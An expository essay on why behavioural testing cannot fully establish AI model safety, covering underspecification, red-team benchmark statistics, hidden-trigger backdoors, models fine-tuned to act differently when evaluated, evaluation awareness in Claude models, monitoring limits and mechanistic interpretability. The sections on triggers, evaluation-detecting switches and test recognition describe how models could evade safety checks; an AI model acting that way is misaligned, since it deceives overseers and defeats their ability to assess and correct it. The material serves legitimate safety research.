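Robert Geirhos and colleagues, among others, had already written about "shortcut learning". D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways that a model can come to rely on a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut improves the score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in the photographs used to train one cancer detector, and the marks reflected information that wasn't otherwise in the image. The most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, so every well-trained model should fail in much the same way on unmarked skin. In the second, a model could score just as well without the shortcut, and how much it relies on the shortcut depends on chance, so retraining with a new random seed should change the failures.

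By this test, BERT's results on swapped sentences look like underspecification, but its results on passives don't, since all 100 versions failed on them. Something the versions share must push them towards the same wrong answer. It could be the MNLI data, BERT's pretraining or its design.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same kind of variation in several fields. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with 50 different seeds. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On versions with changed brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

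The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of these photographs does not easily explain the difference. The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. Accuracy on patients with one skin type varied more than chance would predict (p = 0.03), but they had checked four skin types. If the checks were independent, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

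The researchers also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The timing of blood tests depends on how ill a patient is, but also on hospital routines, which may change. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each reversed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time information did equally well on the standard test, so the developers could have removed that shortcut without lowering the score.

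For language, they pretrained a large BERT model five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI but varied widely on HANS and on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would have been little better for HANS than picking one at random. The pretraining seed also mattered, which McCoy and colleagues had suspected but not tested.

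Another 100 models, which had to decide whom a pronoun refers to, were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. D'Amour and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's preference for "he" or "she" with a given profession and the proportion of women in that profession. It was 0.26 for one model and 0.51 for another, and was almost unrelated to accuracy. An employer who screened job applications with one of these models could not tell from its accuracy how closely its preferences followed those proportions.

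### Whether scale narrows the spread

BERT is small by current standards, and defenders of held-out testing can reply that larger models, with more varied pretraining, are trained on enough cases where the rules give different answers to learn the same rule. Some evidence supports this. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the next-word predictions of identically designed models differed. The predictions moved apart during training and then converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smallest. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three models with different seeds mostly agreed on which grammatical constructions they had learned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.02 and was below 0.16 in nine out of ten conditions.

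Fehlauer and colleagues also found less convergence on rare words than on common ones, and in *From Parallels to Divergence* the larger gaps tended to be on constructions that the models had only partly learned. Inputs on which a shortcut fails are often unusual, so average agreement is a poor guide to whether models agree on them.

Greater model size can even widen the spread between runs at first. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on a task with short sequences and tested on longer ones. The smallest models all failed. At larger sizes the runs split sharply into successes and failures, and at still larger sizes most succeeded. Models with a single layer failed at every width, although they were perfect on sequences of the training length. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar sudden,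 random gains in language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger image model with much more pretraining than ResNet-50. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of a set of photographs taken in unusual settings, compared with 51% for two copies of ResNet-50. But the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was higher for BiT than for ResNet-50 on those photographs (0.5 points versus 0.2) and on images with altered contrast (1.9 versus 0.8), though lower on pixelated images (0.8 versus 2.4). All the copies of BiT started from the same pretrained weights, whereas the copies of ResNet-50 were trained from scratch, so BiT's results might have varied more if its pretraining had been repeated for each copy.

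These experiments all used models much smaller than today's leading ones. To repeat the BERT experiment on a leading model, developers would have to train it many times, and they normally release only one version. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that versions trained from other random seeds are unavailable for most models, apart from a few research collections. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) adds that even fine-tuning is expensive enough to make comparisons across seeds rare for large models. How much the largest models would vary between training runs is therefore unknown.

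Even a narrow spread would not settle the original dispute, because models can give the same answer and still be wrong, as all 100 versions of BERT were about passives. A customer with a single large model needs to know how it performs on the inputs where the rules give different answers, and can find out by testing it on them.

### How often the rules diverge in use

Another defence of treating models with equal scores as equally good is that the inputs on which they diverge may be too rare to matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the best evidence for treating them this way. Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The luckiest and unluckiest runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set, but most of that was noise. When he split the test images in half, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02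 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores.

These runs still made different errors. About 64% of them got one image wrong and about 39% got another wrong, and whether a run got the first right was almost unrelated to whether it got the second right. The choice of run doesn't matter to a user who cares only about average accuracy on images from the same source as the training data. But Jordan did find real differences in accuracy between runs of the larger version of BERT, and between runs tested on data from a different source.

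In the 95% example, let d be the proportion of inputs in use on which the two rules give different answers. The shortcut model's accuracy is 1 − d, and the intended-rule model's accuracy is 95% whatever the value of d. If d is 1%, the shortcut model is right 99% of the time and is the better choice on average. At 5% they tie, and at 20% the shortcut model's accuracy falls to 80%. The defence is sound when d is small and stays small. A held-out test can estimate d only for the source of its own data, and only if someone has identified the items on which the rules differ. Jordan's experiments do not measure d.

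An average can also hide which people a model's errors affect. Suppose 100 clinics each send the same number of photographs to a diagnostic model, and five of them use a new camera. A model that follows the intended rule is right 95% of the time in every clinic. A model that follows the shortcut also averages 95% overall, but it is always right in 95 clinics and always wrong in the five with the new camera, so all its errors affect patients at those five.

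D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers write a separate test for each thing a model must do in use, and choose among equally accurate models by the results. One test can't replace the others. Across their 100 NLI models, HANS scores had almost no correlation with scores on most of the other stress tests, so a model that didn't rely on word overlap was no more likely to handle spelling errors well.

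## What can be concluded when testing finds no failure

A model that passes a separate test for everything it has to do may still have faults, as the even-or-odd programs showed. But under certain conditions, a tester can use these results to calculate an upper limit on how often the model can fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails none of 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

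A model at that limit would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to resemble the uses the claim covers. For example, after retraining, the Go program KataGo won all 50 games against its old opponent, which put that opponent's true win rate below about 6%. That limit didn't apply to the improved opponent that followed.

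The trials must also be independent, but testers often write many prompts by rewording a few. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as roughly 880 independent prompts, since 3,000/(1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 882. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

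To show how often users would receive a harmful response, the tester also has to count harmful responses, not just the prompts that led to them. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

Finally, the scorer must detect every failure. If it misses half of them, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures limit the true failure rate only to about 1 in 500. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same model outputs with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores. The proportion counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

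### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's paper is about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. It asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at rate p or at half that rate. The chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

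((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

No other result favours the lower rate as strongly. This ratio therefore limits how reassuring a test with a given number of prompts can be. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model shows no failures on them, and its true failure rate is one of two values. If those values are 1% and 0.5%, the result divides the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it divides the odds by only about 1.3, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

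The table shows how many prompts a model must pass without a failure to shift the odds by a given factor, according to Kaur.

| Higher rate | Odds divided by 2 | Odds divided by 10 | Odds divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds need to shift depends on the stakes. Someone who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should require testing to lower those odds by a factor of 100. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

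Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, recommends skilled attacks over large fixed sets of prompts, so readers may want to check the argument for themselves. The derivation is correct and, as Kaur says, elementary. But "acceptable risk" in these calculations means only half the higher failure rate. A clean AdvBench result that favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% favours a model that would still give 5,000 harmful answers to a million such prompts.

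The abstract also claims that, for common harms, a clean result can outweigh a single reproduced failure. At a rate of 1% this is misleading, because both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five of 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. Kaur acknowledges this in the body of the paper. For AdvBench, the higher rate must be between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for a single failure to favour it and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

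### Eight test suites

Kaur then compares eight public test suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items, with these requirements. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing any one of the seven largest suites without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, no suite is large enough to meet that 5% limit, and the model would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, a suite would need about 300,000 prompts, more than 140 times the size of the largest.

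Testers need even more prompts to show that a new model is safer than an old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 3,700 prompts for each model. A test with AdvBench would have only a 23% chance of detecting it.

The audit uses the sizes of the suites and assumed harm rates, not the results of testing any model. It also treats very different suites alike. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the comparison, arguing that developers cite all eight in support of releasing a model.

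Even a very large test suite may not resemble later use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. Prompts in the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. This is unsurprising, because most users don't make harmful requests. Real attacks might look much more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

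### Failures that depend on a hidden condition

Two preprints from February 2026 consider the worst case, in which a model's failures depend on a condition that rarely or never occurs in tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calls this condition a trigger. For example, one model might never fail, while another fails whenever the trigger is present but otherwise gives the same answers. If the trigger occurs in 1 in 10,000 test inputs but in half of the inputs in use, a tester who draws 1,000 test inputs at random has about a 90% chance of never meeting it, in which case both models give the same answers. Since one model fails 0% of the time in use and the other 50%, any failure-rate estimate based on those answers must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

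Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is how often the trigger occurs in tests, δ is how often it occurs in use, m is the number of tests, and L is how much worse the model does when the trigger is present. In the example this comes to 11 points. It is lower than 25 partly because the tests may meet the trigger and partly because the proof is cautious.

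Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads that rarely have snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows often. This mismatch is realistic, but the proof applies only to testers who sample passively from the test distribution, and a tester who thinks of snow can choose to test the car in it.

The result is much weaker for testers who choose their own inputs. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so no strategy finds it faster than guessing. But a trigger scattered like this is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The guaranteed error is only about 2 in 100,000 with the same values of ε and m.

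Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large gap that persists despite an active search. The model contains a secret check, and its inputs in use contain a key that passes the check but that a tester can't feasibly find. Somebody would have to build such a model deliberately and supply the keys, which could happen in sabotage but is unlikely in ordinary training. Srivastava says that the results concern worst cases and don't imply that typical models behave this way. The extension to triggers with less clear-cut effects contains an error, because its formula gives zero where it should reproduce the main result for active testers. The main results don't depend on this extension.

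The other preprint, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), assumes that testing covers a finite set of situations, that a model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and that there are two possible models that behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. It follows that the tests can't tell those two models apart. The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional on it. The result's practical importance depends on how easily such models arise.

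Santos-Grueiro showed that it is easy to deliberately make a model that behaves differently under evaluation than in use. He fine-tuned a small language model on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described actual use. On new prompts with the same instructions, it gave the intended label every time. When he reworded the instructions, it gave the intended label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds.

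That fragility would make the second behaviour harder to find. The model output "comply" only once in the 2,880 reworded cases, so a tester who didn't know the exact instructions would probably have missed the behaviour. However, the many invalid answers would have been a warning. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a switch.

In a simulation in the same paper, a much simpler cue had this effect. One programmed agent always took a safe path across a grid containing lava, and another did so only where there were guardrails. When every test layout had guardrails, both agents failed less than 0.01% of the time in 100,000 runs. When only half of the layouts had them, the second agent failed 48% of the time. Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have revealed that the second agent was unsafe without them.

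### Models that can recognise a test

Language models may respond to signs that they are being tested, as the second agent did to guardrails. If a model does this, more results from the same recognisable test would not show how it behaves in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

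Researchers can count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it is being tested, or they can ask it afterwards. The two methods can give opposite impressions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures that Anthropic published from work by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations as tests, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only unprompted mentions would have suggested that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. Interpreting the results from asking also requires knowing how often each model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

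The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by measuring how often the Beam model said, unprompted, that it was being tested. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it has failed to recognise a test.

A model may also contain information that is never stated in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use the activations of six openly available models to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the models use the information when they answer.

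Older evidence points the other way. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged it "weakly implausible" that those models had situational awareness, a broader property that includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. But the verdict depended on how strictly they scored the studies, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the period they covered.

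A model may often recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To check whether its behaviour changes, a tester can give it the same task with and without signs of a test, as in a minimal pair, and compare its behaviour. If the behaviour differs, the absence of failures is evidence only about situations that look like tests.

### More realistic tests

Making tests harder to recognise can reduce this problem. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use, based on how well the model's inputs reveal whether it is being tested. For example, if the best possible guess from the inputs is right 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is helpful for common failures but not for rare ones, because a model that never fails in tests could still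 fail in 10% of uses.

Some tests will look suspicious however carefully people write them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. But if people later give models the same tasks in real use, the models should be similarly suspicious then, and the test can still represent how they will behave. Testers most need to avoid clues that occur only in tests, such as implausible company names or unfinished files.

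None of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had high external validity, meaning good grounds for applying the results outside the experiment. For the most dangerous abilities, they think researchers may not be able to achieve it responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to let a model try to copy itself across the internet without permission to see whether it can.

### Searching harder

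A clean result can be much more informative when testers actively search for failures. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that finds a harmful output in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results if unsafe models gave harmful outputs 0.1% of the time and acceptable models 0.05% of the time.

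A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a clean result reassuring if the campaign succeeds against acceptable models almost as often. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by less than one failed campaign of the better kind does.

Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the calculation. Testers could estimate the first by running the campaign on a model known to have the fault, though developers seldom publish such figures. The second is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Each campaign counts as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the attacker chooses each attempt in light of the last. If the model being tested recognises the campaign and behaves differently, while the reference model doesn't, the tester will overestimate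 how much a clean result shows.

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue more generally in *Pseudointelligence* that any claim about a model's ability is relative to an evaluator. They borrow the idea from the theory of random numbers. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land. Similarly, they call a model pseudointelligent with respect to a class of evaluators and a set of abilities if those evaluators can rarely tell it apart from a system that really has those abilities.

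In their definition, an evaluator e asks a series of questions, possibly choosing each in light of earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects the system. It fails to distinguish a model g from the true ability μ if

|Pr(e accepts g) − Pr(e accepts μ)| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. A larger or better-resourced class of evaluators may include one that can tell the difference. On this view, a report that a model passed should say who tested it, how many examples and how much computing they had, and whether they could ask follow-up questions. Murty and colleagues add that developers should spend more on evaluation as they spend more on models, and that a model can't support a claim about its own intelligence by acting as its own evaluator. They leave for later work the question of how much an evaluator needs in order to test a given model.

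### Forecasting and monitoring

Besides recording whether a prompt made the model fail, a tester can estimate the chance that it will do so, even when that chance is tiny. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance, called the prompt's elicitation probability, and found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the number of prompts.

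Suppose the highest probability of failure on any single prompt is one in a billion among 100 prompts, one in ten million among 1,000, and one in 100,000 among 10,000. A tester who tried each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But if the highest probability keeps rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will reach one in ten among a million prompts. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested.

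*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar check. The researchers took 309 questions with 25 paraphrases of each, estimated the risk on 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts, and used that estimate to predict the risk on the rest. The predictions were reliable, but both parts came from the same collection, so the check doesn't show that the method would predict the risk on a new kind of prompt. With either method, the test prompts still need to represent later use.

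Monitoring after release avoids this problem because it observes real use. By the rule of three, a million monitored uses without a failure would put the rate below about 3 in a million, provided the monitor catches every failure and the uses are independent. If it catches only one failure in ten, the limit is about 3 in 100,000. The record can also become out of date if the users or tasks change.

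Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. Developers of a spam filter or a shopping assistant can often then correct the fault and compensate the people affected. But Uuk and colleagues call monitoring "necessary but insufficient" for the most serious cases of AI systems escaping human control, because people might be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

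## Why identical behaviour leaves the computation open

Even a tester who could try every possible input would learn only what a model outputs, not how it computes those outputs. For example, suppose the task is to output "yes" if four bits contain an even number of 1s, and "no" otherwise. One program compares the first bit with the second and the third with the fourth, and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Another program follows the same steps but compares the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth. The two programs give the same output for all 16 possible inputs.

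Models with equal test scores usually disagree on some input, but these two programs never do, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its responses. He was attacking a refined version of the Turing test, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. For the sake of argument, he assumed that "sensible" had been satisfactorily defined.

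People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who record all those in which at least one side's contributions are sensible. When a user types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and outputs the next sentence. When the user replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It responds sensibly to whatever the user types, so it meets the definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

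The machine resembles the five-entry table in the even-or-odd example, but no entries are missing, so no remark would expose it within the hour.

Block claims only that at least one kind of information processing is incompatible with intelligence. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, so an imaginary machine is enough to refute it.

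This is a good reply to someone defending the definition, but it matters less to someone testing a real model. A network with a trillion weights can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so if it responds sensibly to a wide range of unfamiliar remarks, the tester can rule out a complete table of responses, though many compact mechanisms remain possible.

Defenders of the definition could add that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block notes that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on internal processing. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, instead rejects his argument on the grounds that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If that is right, the example gives no reason to examine those processes.

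### Marr's levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

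The two four-bit programs match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Two copies of the first program running on different makes of chip would differ only at the implementation level. Anyone asking whether two systems compute in the same way therefore has to say which level they mean.

Complete access to a system's parts doesn't provide a higher-level explanation of the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who can record and alter any activity in a brain. They note that many researchers, including Marr, have argued that such scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Anyone with a neural network's weights already has this kind of access, but recording every activation doesn't by itself explain the algorithm.

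### Two ways to add on a clock

Training can produce different algorithms for the same task. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier research found that small networks trained on this task used the Clock algorithm, which represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks often use another method, called the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers' positions on the clock face. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock, and for 1 and 1 it lies at 1 o'clock. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. The network can therefore get the sum from the line the midpoint is on, as though it had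 cut the clock face into pizza slices and paired each slice with the opposite one.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and the strength of their attention (the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input), the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

If a Clock network and a Pizza network both add correctly, a tester who sees only their answers can't distinguish them, but one who also sees the probabilities behind the answers might. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so a single copy of the Pizza algorithm should favour the right answer less strongly.

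*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later gave a description that covers both kinds of network. It reports that each kind contains groups of neurons that favour evenly spaced numbers, such as roughly every fourth number. The groups' contributions add up, and the number with the most combined support becomes the answer. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. The two findings are compatible because networks can carry out the same abstract algorithm through different detailed steps, which means that Marr's middle level itself contains finer levels.

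### If only prediction matters

The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, held that differences in mechanism don't matter in themselves. If a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, he would credit it with the same implicit knowledge of that language as a person, even if its internal mechanism were entirely different.

A practical version of this view is that someone who only wants to predict a system's outputs gains nothing by learning which of two mechanisms it uses, if both give the same output for every input. For example, a person can use the four-bit program without knowing which bits it compares.

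That is true as long as the mechanisms agree on every input, but testers of language models can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For them, the mechanism is evidence about the inputs they haven't tried. In the even-or-odd example, Potts read the second program and could then predict that it would fail on "sixteen".

Systems with identical behaviour can also respond differently when someone modifies or damages them. Suppose a fault makes the first comparison in each four-bit program always return a match. The first program then gives the wrong answer for the eight inputs whose first and second bits differ, and the second program gives the wrong answer for the eight whose first and third bits differ. An engineer who plans to compress or retrain a network might need to know about such differences even if its users do not.

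Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms. They consider behaviour-based measures unreliable against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Someone who cares only about prediction can accept this, because such a model would eventually behave differently. But the survey also warns that a partial or incorrect account of a mechanism can create false confidence.

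### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers can test an account of a mechanism by changing the network while it runs. In an interchange intervention, they take an internal value from a run on one input and put it into a run on another.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for the four-bit task. Two of its hidden units handle the first pair of bits. One computes the first bit minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. Both units output 0 if the bits match. Two other hidden units do the same for the second pair.

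Suppose the hypothesis is that the first two units carry the answer to "do the first two bits match?" A test of it could go as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1101. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "no". The two units are both at 0.
2. Run it on a donor input, 1000. The first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the output is again "no". The two units are at 1 and 0.
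3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the two units with the donor's values, 1 and 0. Let the rest of the network continue as usual.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. If the hypothesis is right, the network should continue as though neither pair matched, and output "yes".

The network does output "yes", although "no" is the right answer for both original inputs. A rival hypothesis is that the two units encode whether the first and third bits match. Those bits differ in both inputs, so under this hypothesis the output should stay "no" after the swap. The swap can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses, which no choice of input could do.

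Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of swaps with the predicted result is the interchange intervention accuracy. If an algorithm correctly predicts the effects of all the relevant interventions as well as the ordinary outputs, it is a causal abstraction of the network. Formally, let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω does the same for interventions. The condition is that, for every i that ω covers,

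τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Changing the network and then translating the resulting state into the algorithm's terms must give the same state as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, compares studying a large network to studying the weather or an economy, where useful descriptions must also leave out most of the detail.

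### Thirty networks with perfect scores

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used interchange interventions to compare networks with the same behaviour. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. All 30 were 100% accurate on six-bit sequences.

Each network had six hidden units. The researchers tested which ones carried the running answer by running the network on two different three-bit beginnings, copying the values of chosen units from one run (the donor) into the other (the base), and continuing the base run with three more bits. The swap succeeded if the final output was right for the donor's beginning. They calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of two beginnings and an ending, and looked for the smallest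 set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

These networks differ internally, but they may still use the same algorithm. All 30 could be updating a single even-or-odd value and storing it in different numbers of units, which Marr would probably have called a difference in implementation. The unit count also depends on the 90% threshold. In one network, it fell from four to three during training when the best set of three units crossed 90%, although the network's accuracy was 100% before and after.

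The preprint also describes two systems with a larger structural difference. In one, four noisy units form loops, and each computes whether an odd number of the other three were on. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which units copy a bit along the line. After two steps, the output matches the input bit in about 58% of trials in both systems (calculated from the published settings). Setting the input and reading the output at that delay therefore can't distinguish the two systems, however many trials are run. Recording one unit between input and output gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

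He and colleagues prove that, for every recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network with the same input-output behaviour. Each equivalence holds only at the chosen delay, so further recordings can reveal a difference between the two networks. Block's machine is a harder case because it responds sensibly throughout the conversation.

### What a claim about mechanism costs

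He and colleagues also work out when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism, and how many trials it needs. Their central quantity, the information distance, measures how much evidence an average trial provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false:

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σₐ wₐ × KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

Here a is an action the experimenter can take, such as swapping a particular set of units, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on it. Pₐ gives the probabilities of the possible results under the real mechanism, and P′ₐ gives them under a rival mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as used in the example of the doctors and the lawyer. The formula assumes the best possible division of trials and the rival that is hardest to rule out with that division.

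If D* is 0, the available experiments can't separate the real mechanism from those for which the claim is false, so no amount of data will establish it. That is the position of someone who claims that the looped system has loops but sees only inputs and outputs at the chosen delay. If D* is above 0, a test that wrongly accepts false claims at most a proportion α of the time, and is sure to accept this true one eventually, needs on average at least

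ln(1/α) / D*

trials. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the true success rate is 95%, D* is about 0.017 and the test needs at least 180 swaps or so. If the true rate is 91%, it needs at least 5,200. The claim is true in both cases, but in the second the mechanism is much closer to one that would make it false.

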